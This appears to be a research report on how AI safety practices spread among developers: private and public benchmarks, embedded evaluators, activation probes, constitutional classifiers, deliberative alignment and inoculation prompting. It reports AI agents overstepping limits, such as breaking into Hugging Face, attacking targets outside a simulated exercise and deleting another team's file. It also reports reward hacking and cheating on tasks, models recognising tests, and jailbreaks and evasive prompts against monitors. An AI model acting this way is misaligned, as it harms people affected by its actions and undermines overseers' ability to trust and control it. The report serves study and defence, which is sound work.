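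For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, most of them in industry. The industry participants used internal tests, not published benchmarks, in their own companies' safety evaluations. These tests changed constantly in response to user logs, feedback and staged attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that companies rarely share these tests or let outsiders examine them.

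People who publish benchmarks often don't know whether anyone uses them. One participant had put a benchmark on a popular website and presented it at a conference but never learned whether other developers used it, and so had little reason to keep improving it. Only one of the five participants regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. Public tests can therefore become outdated because nobody reports using them, and companies then have another reason to rely on private ones.

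Five people recruited mainly through professional contacts can't represent an industry. Their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language, and developers may treat tests for hacking or biological weapons differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows developers using both internal and public tests. To test whether a model could do AI research, one developer used two internal task collections along with public ones, while another used RE-Bench, an open test published in November 2024. The institute compiled its table in July 2025, so RE-Bench reached a major developer within eight months. A good public test can evidently spread about as fast as reasoning models did.

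### Reasons to keep a test secret

There is a good reason to keep tests secret. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data, and a model may then pass because it has seen the answers. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues, who estimates an expiry date for every dataset he publishes, said that a question is valid only until its author shares it with someone. Developers can also train deliberately for public tests, as DeepSeek may have done with V4 Pro.

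OpenAI took precautions of this kind with Astra. It built several alignment tests only after training had finished, so the model could not have been trained on them. For a jailbreak test, it took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to create training data. Both precautions depend on the test being new to the model, and a published test soon stops being new.

Familiar scenarios may also be easier for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI argues that a result is as suspect when the model reasons about how it will be graded as when it saw the questions in training. Tests of biological or cyber weapons pose a further danger, as Bucknall and colleagues noted, because the questions themselves contain sensitive knowledge.

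But outsiders can't criticise a secret test. If only the company that wrote it sees it, a weak test can look reassuring for years, and several companies may spend money solving the same problem. Hardy and colleagues recommend keeping some data private while being open about what a test covers and what it is for. Petri and Inspect make this fairly easy, because their users can share the software and keep the scenarios private. AISI did this when it built a new test for Astra on its internal version of Petri.

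Another solution is to let a few outsiders examine the private tests. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a plan for its staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI studying how well the company's internal alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce expects to report to the public as well as to OpenAI. Three other groups, Apollo, METR and Goodfire, will also work inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

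Pledges to adopt this practice spread quickly, but full adoption has been slower. Anthropic was first to pledge that it would host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI announced its four agreements about nine weeks later, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the agreements fell short of employee-level access. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported that Apollo's head of research complained in December that OpenAI had limited Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Even the narrower version goes beyond adoption on paper, since OpenAI has agreed to let outsiders in, but it isn't yet the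 practice Altman promised to copy.

### Acting on the results

Outsiders have the most difficulty seeing whether a developer acts on a test. One software developer told Hardy and colleagues, "I've never seen someone launch or not launch" on the basis of a benchmark. Other participants said that a bad score could lead a team to look for a mistake or replace the planned version of a model shortly before release, but that a good score was rarely decisive. Most of these people were talking about benchmarks in general, and the interviews took place in September 2024, before many of the current safety rules existed.

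In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI then introduced what it calls "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model like Astra must go through before employees can use it widely. It also paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards. OpenAI had plenty of testing software and staff before the break-in, so the incident seems to have changed its priorities more than its capacity to run tests.

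A test that can block a release still depends on where the company sets the failing score, and outside findings can't necessarily block one. When AISI gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI published these findings in the document released with Astra. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers' use of the model, which it said took a significant amount of computing power.

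Apollo had three days to test Astra. In about half of the runs with the most reasoning, Astra wrote that it was being tested. Given the short testing time and the model's frequent awareness of being tested, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

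## Which interpretability tools have been taken up by more than one developer?

Any test of behaviour can run into the problem Apollo had with Astra, which often recognised that it was being tested. Interpretability tools could help because they don't rely on a model's answers alone. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all worked on two of these tools, the sparse autoencoder and the activation probe. The sparse autoencoder spread quickly among research teams but has had little visible use in products. The activation probe is older and much simpler, and by July 2026 all three companies had used it on customers' conversations.

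Both tools read *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in these lists seldom means much by itself, because a layer represents more concepts than it has numbers, and each number plays a part in many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to separate the concepts. Its encoder turns the original list h into a much longer list of "features", z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then approximately rebuilds h from the few features that are active. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and guess what it stands for, such as a particular language or the past tense.

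Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective, which is to make this total as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Ω(z)

ĥ is the rebuilt list, so the first term measures the error in rebuilding. Ω(z) is a penalty for using many or strong features, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Suppose one set of features gives an error of 0.05 and a penalty of 3, and a simpler set gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.08 and 0.275, so training favors the more accurate set. With λ at 0.5, the totals are 1.55 and 1.50, so training favors the simpler set. The objective doesn't measure whether features make sense to people or match how the model works, but researchers hope that sparsity will produce features that do.

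Anthropic published an influential demonstration of sparse autoencoders on a small model in October 2023, shortly after outside researchers led by Hoagy Cunningham released similar results. Google DeepMind published a modified version in April 2024, and OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 in June. That summer Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope, a free collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. The two rivals followed Anthropic's paper within six to eight months, about as fast as rivals later copied reasoning models. They also changed the design. OpenAI's version keeps a fixed number of features active, while one of Google DeepMind's learns a threshold for each feature.

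All of this was research, the second of the five stages of spread. Most of the evidence on whether the tool was useful came later, and much of it was disappointing. A review of 138 studies by Lamsiyah and colleagues describes one that tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Adjusting the model with sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while adding the difference between average activations scored 84.5. The two methods were applied to different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap. In other studies, classifiers built on these features did well against weak baselines but lost much of their advantage against better ones. On some measures of interpretability, autoencoders trained on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, scored about the same as those trained on real models.

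OpenAI's results were more encouraging. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found that when computing power is limited, probes using sparse autoencoder features detect unwanted behaviour better than probes using raw activations. Google DeepMind, however, moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards what its researchers call pragmatic interpretability. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) connects this move to studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes, or no better than random baselines.

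Research groups copied the sparse autoencoder before anyone had shown it was useful in a product. They had good scientific reasons, since a sparse autoencoder may find a concept nobody was looking for, whereas a classifier finds only what its trainers thought to label. Comparisons between classifiers don't measure that advantage. But a developer that wants to block dangerous requests already knows what to look for, and a classifier is a simpler tool that is hard to improve on for that job.

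### How an activation probe works

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates, for example, whether a user is asking for help with a weapon. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To train the probe, researchers run labelled harmful and harmless conversations through the model and record its activations. They then adjust the probe's weights w and constant b until its probabilities fit the labels, leaving the model unchanged.

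Probes need little extra computation because they only add a final sum over activations the model already computes to answer the user. Anthropic's researchers estimated that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor as small as Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), a group from universities and independent laboratories, reported in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that their probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, using roughly a millionth of the computation.

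### Anthropic's search for a cheaper monitor

Anthropic was looking for ways to reduce the computing used by its existing safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers. Introduced in 2025, these are separate language models that screen prompts and answers for help with biological and other weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden content, had Claude generate examples of both, and trained the classifiers on them. The system added about 23% to the computing needed to run the model. It also refused 0.38% of real queries, and most of those users presumably had no interest in weapons.

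Later that year, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested ways to do the same job with computation the model was already doing, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the early outside work on sparse autoencoders, was by then at Anthropic. A simple probe performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Retraining only the model's last layer as a classifier worked better but took more computation. The team also tried a cascade, in which a lightweight classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious prompts to a more computationally demanding one. This cut computation more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy.

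The simplest probes worked poorly on long prompts because they averaged scores over the whole text. Suppose a prompt of 10,000 tokens contains ten dangerous tokens in a row that each score 0.9, and the rest score 0.01. The average is about 0.01, so the prompt looks harmless. The team instead used a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token. In the example, the running average rises to about 0.9 by the tenth dangerous token.

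The study's attack prompts came from people who had been trying to defeat other classifiers on other models, so the results didn't show how well probes would work against someone attacking them directly. Anthropic published the method but gave only illustrative cost figures, because it did not want to reveal its models' design.

### The two papers of January 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) each described a system ready for use in products. Both systems combined a probe with a language model in a cascade.

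| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse it looks for | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| What the probe reads | Prompts and answers, at every layer | Prompts only, at one middle layer |
| Share passed to a language model | About 5.5% | About 8% in one version |
| Saving compared with using a language model on everything | About 40-fold | About 50-fold in one version |
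| False alarms | Whole system flagged 0.05% of real queries | Probe alone flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions |

The false-alarm rates don't show that Anthropic's system is better, because Anthropic measured a complete cascade on a month of real traffic, while Google measured a probe alone on test prompts. Google's subject was also harder to classify, because a request to attack a system can look almost the same as a request to defend one.

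Anthropic's probe scores each token as Claude writes its answer. When a score is high enough, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. The combination worked better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

The improvement in false alarms is smaller than the published figure suggests. Anthropic compares the new system's false-alarm rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original, but its rebuilt version of the original flagged only 0.073%. A cascade without probes flagged 0.036%, slightly less than the new system. The large gain was in efficiency, since the new system needed 3.5% as much computing as the rebuilt one.

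Anthropic also paid people to attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness and no method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions. The rate of serious weaknesses was lower than for the cascade without probes, but that cascade's rate would have produced only about 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be chance. The probe by itself raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers.

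Google's researchers concentrated on long prompts. A standard probe trained on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in very long ones, and training on long prompts would have cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues changed the probe to score short stretches of text and keep the highest score. The new probe missed only 3% of attacks in long prompts, although its training data contained none. The researchers set the alarm threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, since almost all users are harmless.

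Even so, the probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of prompts that another model had written to evade detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor, missed 14% and 21% respectively. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence, and warn that many of their results have wide margins of error. The study still informed Google's decisions, and by January 2026 the company had put probes into public versions of Gemini. It gave no false-alarm rate for live traffic.

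### Independent invention or copying?

Google's January paper built on work Anthropic had published the year before, though neither company's January paper appears to have been copied from the other. Kramár and colleagues at Google used Anthropic's 2025 running-average probe as a baseline, credited Anthropic's earlier study of cascades, and called Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* "concurrent work". *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not mention the Google study in its discussion of related research. A research digest, *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), was therefore only partly right to describe the two papers as independent work that had arrived at strikingly similar designs.

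Both teams also borrowed from McKenzie and colleagues. Anthropic adapted their way of giving more weight to the most suspicious tokens, and Google adapted their way of scoring short stretches of text. Anthropic also noted that OpenAI already had a two-step screen, in which a fast classifier identified sensitive topics and a slower model judged the content. Because ideas moved between companies in several directions and through outside researchers, it is hard to name one inventor or say how long Google took to adopt probes. Google had probes in Gemini within about a year of Anthropic's first study, but it had probably been working on them for some time.

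### OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to its products in July 2026, about seven months after Anthropic began its month of live testing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the classifiers detect signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. The system then pauses the answer while a second model checks it, and the answer either continues or stops. OpenAI reported that its whole screening system caught 94.8% of a difficult set of biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases, but gave no figures for cost or false alarms. AISI found ways around the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, and OpenAI fixed the specific weaknesses that AISI reported.

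The new classifiers covered GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but not Luna, the cheapest of the three models. OpenAI had reached the third stage of adoption, use on a released model, but not the fourth, use on all models. It trains a separate probe for each model because activation patterns differ, and this extra work might explain why Luna was left out, though OpenAI did not give a reason. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes as the first layer in monitoring the company's own AI agents, so OpenAI was using probes to detect misbehaviour by its models as well as misuse by customers.

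A smaller developer, Reflection AI, has built a probe for its Beam model. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) adapted Anthropic's training method and compared their design with probes similar to those at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 reading the text. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on more than a million labelled passages, while Kimi was a general-purpose model following instructions. The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from outside the training data. This is good evidence that the method has been reproduced in research. The team also tested the probe on realistic serving software, which is not the same as using it on customers' traffic.

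It is unclear whether Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers use probes in their products, since a developer can add one without users noticing. Developers of open-weight models have less to gain from probes, because a probe protects only the service that runs it. DeepSeek or Moonshot could use one to screen conversations on its own website, but this would not affect copies of its model on other people's computers.

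### Interpretability in pre-release audits

In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to look for problems that ordinary tests might miss. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses words instead of numerical features. One language model turns an activation into a short description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate rebuilding. In the audit, the tool revealed cases in which Claude apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so, which a transcript would not show.

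Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so Anthropic checked these findings with other methods. It also released the code and trained versions for open models, which should make the tool easier to copy. Two of the researchers knew the weaknesses of the older tool, sparse autoencoders, from studying it elsewhere. Subhash Kantamneni had led one of the studies that compared sparse autoencoders with stronger baselines, and Dan Mossing came from OpenAI, a direct rival, and had co-written its study.

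There is less evidence of such audits at other developers. OpenAI's alignment tests for GPT-5.6 included simulations of real use and checks of the model's written reasoning, neither of which requires reading activations. Seth and Sankarapu describe a retreat from deeper interpretability among the largest companies, with Anthropic as the main exception. They also cite an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the training data. That comparison can't show how much the tools contributed, because the losing team also had less information. OpenAI may soon do more interpretability work, since one of the groups it agreed to host in November 2026, Goodfire, specialises in it.

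### Why probes reached products

Cost explains much of the contrast between probes and sparse autoencoders. Most safeguards add an expense, but a probe could reduce one that Anthropic already had. A developer that screens every conversation with a language model can save most of that money by switching to a cascade that includes a probe. A sparse autoencoder offers no such saving, since the developer has to train it and work out what its features mean, and a simple probe may still do the particular job better.

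Probes are also easier to add to a product than a safeguard that changes how the model behaves, because they don't change the model and the developer can adjust the threshold at any time. But they still take work. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live systems, explains that a server processes tokens from many users at once, so the software has to track which activations belong to which user. Reflection AI's probe cut output by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users when it shared the model's chips, and by 0.6% when it had its own chip. Google's researchers thanked 15 colleagues for their work on adding probes to Gemini, and a small company may not be able to spare that many people.

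Developers took up probes after they began to fear that their models could help people make weapons or attack computer systems. In 2025 Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that its newest model needed stronger protections against weapons misuse, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could help with some stages of such work. Training a model to refuse had not proved reliable enough, so the companies needed to monitor conversations as well. They chose probes because probes take little compute, but that doesn't explain the timing, since Kramár and colleagues trace the simple probe back to 2016 and it took little compute then too.

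Activation probes come close to being an innovation that needs little money and little reorganisation, a kind missing from Horowitz's cases. His theory predicts that such innovations spread quickly, and probes did, at least among three rich companies that had already decided to screen for misuse. Probes lower the cost of screening, so they would save nothing for a developer that doesn't screen.

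## How widely have training safeguards been copied?

A training safeguard changes the model's own behaviour, unlike a probe or a filter. It is hard to identify from outside because refusals look much the same whichever training method produced them, so most evidence of copying comes from what developers write about their own training. Several rivals have described using Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Academic researchers reproduced the main idea of deliberative alignment within months of OpenAI publishing it in 2024, but there is no clear evidence that a rival has used it in a product. Anthropic is the only large developer known to use inoculation prompting, which dates from 2025.

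### Constitutional AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs people to compare a model's answers, including many unpleasant ones. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a model make the judgements about harm, using 16 written principles they called a constitution. People still judged which answers were helpful.

The training had two phases. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful answered a request meant to provoke a harmful reply. The researchers showed it one of the principles and asked it to criticise its answer and write a better one. For example, when a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, the first answer named an app, and the rewritten one said that doing so would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers did this four times for each of 182,831 requests and trained a new model on the rewritten answers.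 In the second phase, that model produced pairs of answers and another model picked the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers then trained a reward model on those choices, as they would have on human ones.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to models trained on human judgements of harm. It was also less evasive and tended to explain its objections, where earlier models had declined to answer.

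Three rivals have since described the method in reports on their own models.

| Developer and model | Date of report | Months after Anthropic's paper | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | 12 | Rewriting and choosing answers to harmful requests, with Google's content policies as the constitution |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | July 2024 | 19 | Generating answers that follow or break written principles, as training examples |
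| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 24 | Using the model's own votes as a reward where answers can't be checked |

These are all released models, the third stage of spread. The lags are upper limits, because a company may use a method well before describing it. That may be partly why they look long compared with the four to nine months rivals took to release reasoning models. Measured from March 2023, when Anthropic released Claude, its first public product, Google was only nine months behind.

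Google called its version "loosely inspired" by Anthropic's. DeepSeek also cited Anthropic's paper but reported the benefit as better performance on open-ended questions, so its version is mostly a capability technique.

Other developers were working on similar ideas. In September 2022, three months before Anthropic's paper, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with 23 written rules and human raters who checked whether its answers broke them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported using the model itself to grade refusals against a written rubric. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this method at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Their version scored 97.1 on a measure that balances safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback. OpenAI seems to have arrived at its method largely on its own.

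All these developers had a financial reason to let a model do the judging. Human judgements are slow and expensive, and a company that changes its policy has to collect new ones. With Constitutional AI or OpenAI's rubrics, it can edit the text and rerun the process.

### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce training data but doesn't teach the finished model to consult them. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI taught its reasoning models the company's safety rules and trained them to think about those rules before answering.

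To make the training examples, the team gave a reasoning model a request along with the relevant part of the safety policy. The model worked out how the policy applied and then answered. A second model, the judge, also had the policy and filtered out poor examples. The team then deleted the policy from the remaining requests and trained on those examples, so that the model had to learn to recall the rules. In a later round of reinforcement learning, the judge scored the answers without access to the reasoning, because the team worried that rewarding the reasoning might teach the model to write deceptive reasoning.

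In one published example, a simple cipher disguised a user's request for advice on avoiding the police. The model decoded the message, recalled the rule that applied and refused.

OpenAI tested its o1 model with StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests combined with jailbreaks. Against the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks for each request, o1 scored 0.88 out of 1 for safety, compared with 0.37 for the older GPT-4o. o1 also responded properly to 93% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. But o1 was also a stronger reasoner than GPT-4o, so the whole difference can't be attributed to deliberative alignment.

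In a later experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research taught two models rules against deceiving people or secretly working against them (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*). After training, the rate of covert misbehaviour fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The trained models also noticed more often that they were in a test, which probably explains part of the fall.

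Researchers outside OpenAI quickly reproduced the basic method. In April 2025, four months after OpenAI's paper, Wang, Tu and colleagues released *STAR-1*, a set of only 1,000 examples in which DeepSeek's R1 reasons about safety policies. When they trained several open-weight reasoning models on it, safety scores rose by an average of 40% and reasoning scores fell by about 1%. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in models trained this way back to their base models. If that is right, a rival could copy the method faithfully and still get a less safe model than OpenAI's.

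OpenAI extended the method to its open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. There is no clear public evidence that Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has used it on a released model. All four have reasoning models and written policies, so they may well train the models to reason about the policies in some way. *STAR-1* needed few resources, so all four probably have the ability to use the method.

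### Inoculation prompting

Reinforcement learning sometimes teaches a model to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might write a program that returns the right answer for the one test it can see and fails on everything else. Anthropic found in August 2026 that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported.

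Developers can reduce cheating by writing better tests, but that can be expensive. Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed training data and changes the accompanying instructions. During training, the developer tells the model that the user wants it to cheat, then removes this instruction before release.

Standard training on examples tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −ln P(answer | instructions)

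Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a particular cheating answer when simply asked to solve a problem. Training on that answer gives a loss of 4.6, which pushes hard to make cheating more likely. If the instructions ask for a cheat, the chance might already be 50%, so the loss is only 0.7 and training does less to change the model's general behavior. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose this explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*, though they call it incomplete.

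In the simplest experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and capital letters, with an added instruction to always speak Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model often wrote in capitals but answered in English. They also trained models on insecure computer code, which can make a model hostile towards people in unrelated conversations. Telling the model in training "You are a malicious, evil assistant" prevented most of that hostility, although the model still wrote insecure code.

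A second team, which included Anthropic researchers, published the same idea in the same month. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on coding answers that all cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before. It had evidently learned something useful about following instructions and writing code from the bad examples. The method also reduced flattery, abusive replies and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

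The instruction's wording matters a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery, but replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that produces the most bad behaviour before training. In four of their five cases, the amount of bad behaviour an instruction produced before training correlated with its later success, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, so the rule could not distinguish between them. Anthropic also noted that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

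These were small experiments, mostly with models trained on fixed examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) gives developers stronger evidence. In it, Anthropic used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks reduced its misbehaviour elsewhere by 75 to 90%, even though it still cheated on nearly every task where it could.

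Anthropic then used the method on its products. According to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), it used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, four months after the first papers.

No other developer is known to have trained a released model this way, though outside researchers have tried the method on rivals' models. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as customers of OpenAI's training service. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested two of Alibaba's Qwen models, which cheated almost every time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

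Inoculation prompting costs almost nothing, its code is public, and a developer can add it to an existing training run by inserting a sentence. If rivals have ignored it for 14 months, the main reason is probably not expense or a lack of tacit knowledge. But outsiders can't see private training data, so a company could have started using the technique the day after reading the paper without anyone else knowing.

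Rivals could also hesitate for technical reasons, because an inoculated model may keep the bad behaviour and show it only in certain conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against the effects of insecure code still misbehaved under some harmless-looking instructions. Africa and Holmes report similar results for a version of the method that mixes in clean examples. When someone typed the training instruction back in, 12 to 32% of answers were misaligned. Replacing the instruction with an artificial word that users cannot type lowered the rate to 8% or less. The replacement worked for cheating but failed for flattery and harassment.

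*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model trained only on examples of cheating with an inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers 7% of the time when given the training instruction, about the same as before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate was 16%. With ordinary instructions, the rate did not change. The effect of an inoculation prompt evidently depends on what else is in the training data, so a company that copies the prompt may not get the paper's result.

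### Cheating rates as indirect evidence

If developers don't disclose how they train their models, the models' behaviour may offer a clue. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. Cheating can mean tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or doing something outside the agent's authority. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was using.

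| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The four open-weight models in the test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1% of runs. The two companies may have an effective safeguard that the others have failed to copy, but these results alone don't establish that.

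A gap in cheating rates between two companies' models can't show that a safety technique failed to spread, because wide gaps also appear within a single company. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google could use its own techniques on both. The two models differ in age and purpose, since Google builds its Flash models to be fast and cheap. Anthropic's Opus 5 likewise cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A model's size, its mix of training tasks and the quality of the automatic graders can all affect how much it cheats.

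A low cheating rate also doesn't show which technique produced it. Anthropic is the only developer known to use inoculation prompting, yet four OpenAI models cheated less than any of Anthropic's. The differences near the top of the table are uncertain too. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, the top of which almost reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score.

An earlier test put the two leading companies in the opposite order. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. A Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates for five models on hacking tasks. OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4 to 14.1% of runs, compared with 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The order may have changed because OpenAI improved its training between July and December,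 especially after the Hugging Face break-in. It could also have changed because the two tests used different models and tasks, and hacking tasks give models more incentive to leave the permitted area.

AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, as well as on how capable the model is. A model's behaviour is therefore some evidence about its training, but we can't tell from it which method the company used. It would be more informative to test successive models from the same developer on the same tasks and look for a sudden drop in cheating after a rival published a safeguard.

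A developer can also be behind on one safeguard and ahead on another. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An overall safety ranking of companies would therefore hide much of what has spread.

### Measuring refusals

In the same week, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched an index of how well models refuse harmful requests. The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and leaves out disputed subjects such as political bias.

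The benchmark's score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would get the top score. Refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones because the harms are so serious. Both kinds of request cover the same subjects, so a model can't do well just by refusing any request that contains certain words.

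This design tests the aim of Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment better than a cheating test does, but it still can't isolate the effect of training. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include classifiers that screen traffic. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without such classifiers, because a determined attacker could do the same. That is a fair way to estimate the risk to the public, but when the results are used as evidence of copying, they could make a Chinese developer's training look worse than an American developer's when the real difference is the use of classifiers.

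*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, also found large differences between the safeguards of four leading models. It proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use.

### Distillation

The research so far suggests that a model trained on the outputs of a safer one mostly learns the behaviour those outputs contain, so it may gain the skill without the safeguards. *STAR-1* passed on safe behaviour because every example showed careful reasoning about a policy. A company that collects a rival's answers to maths and coding problems will get few refusals for its model to learn from.

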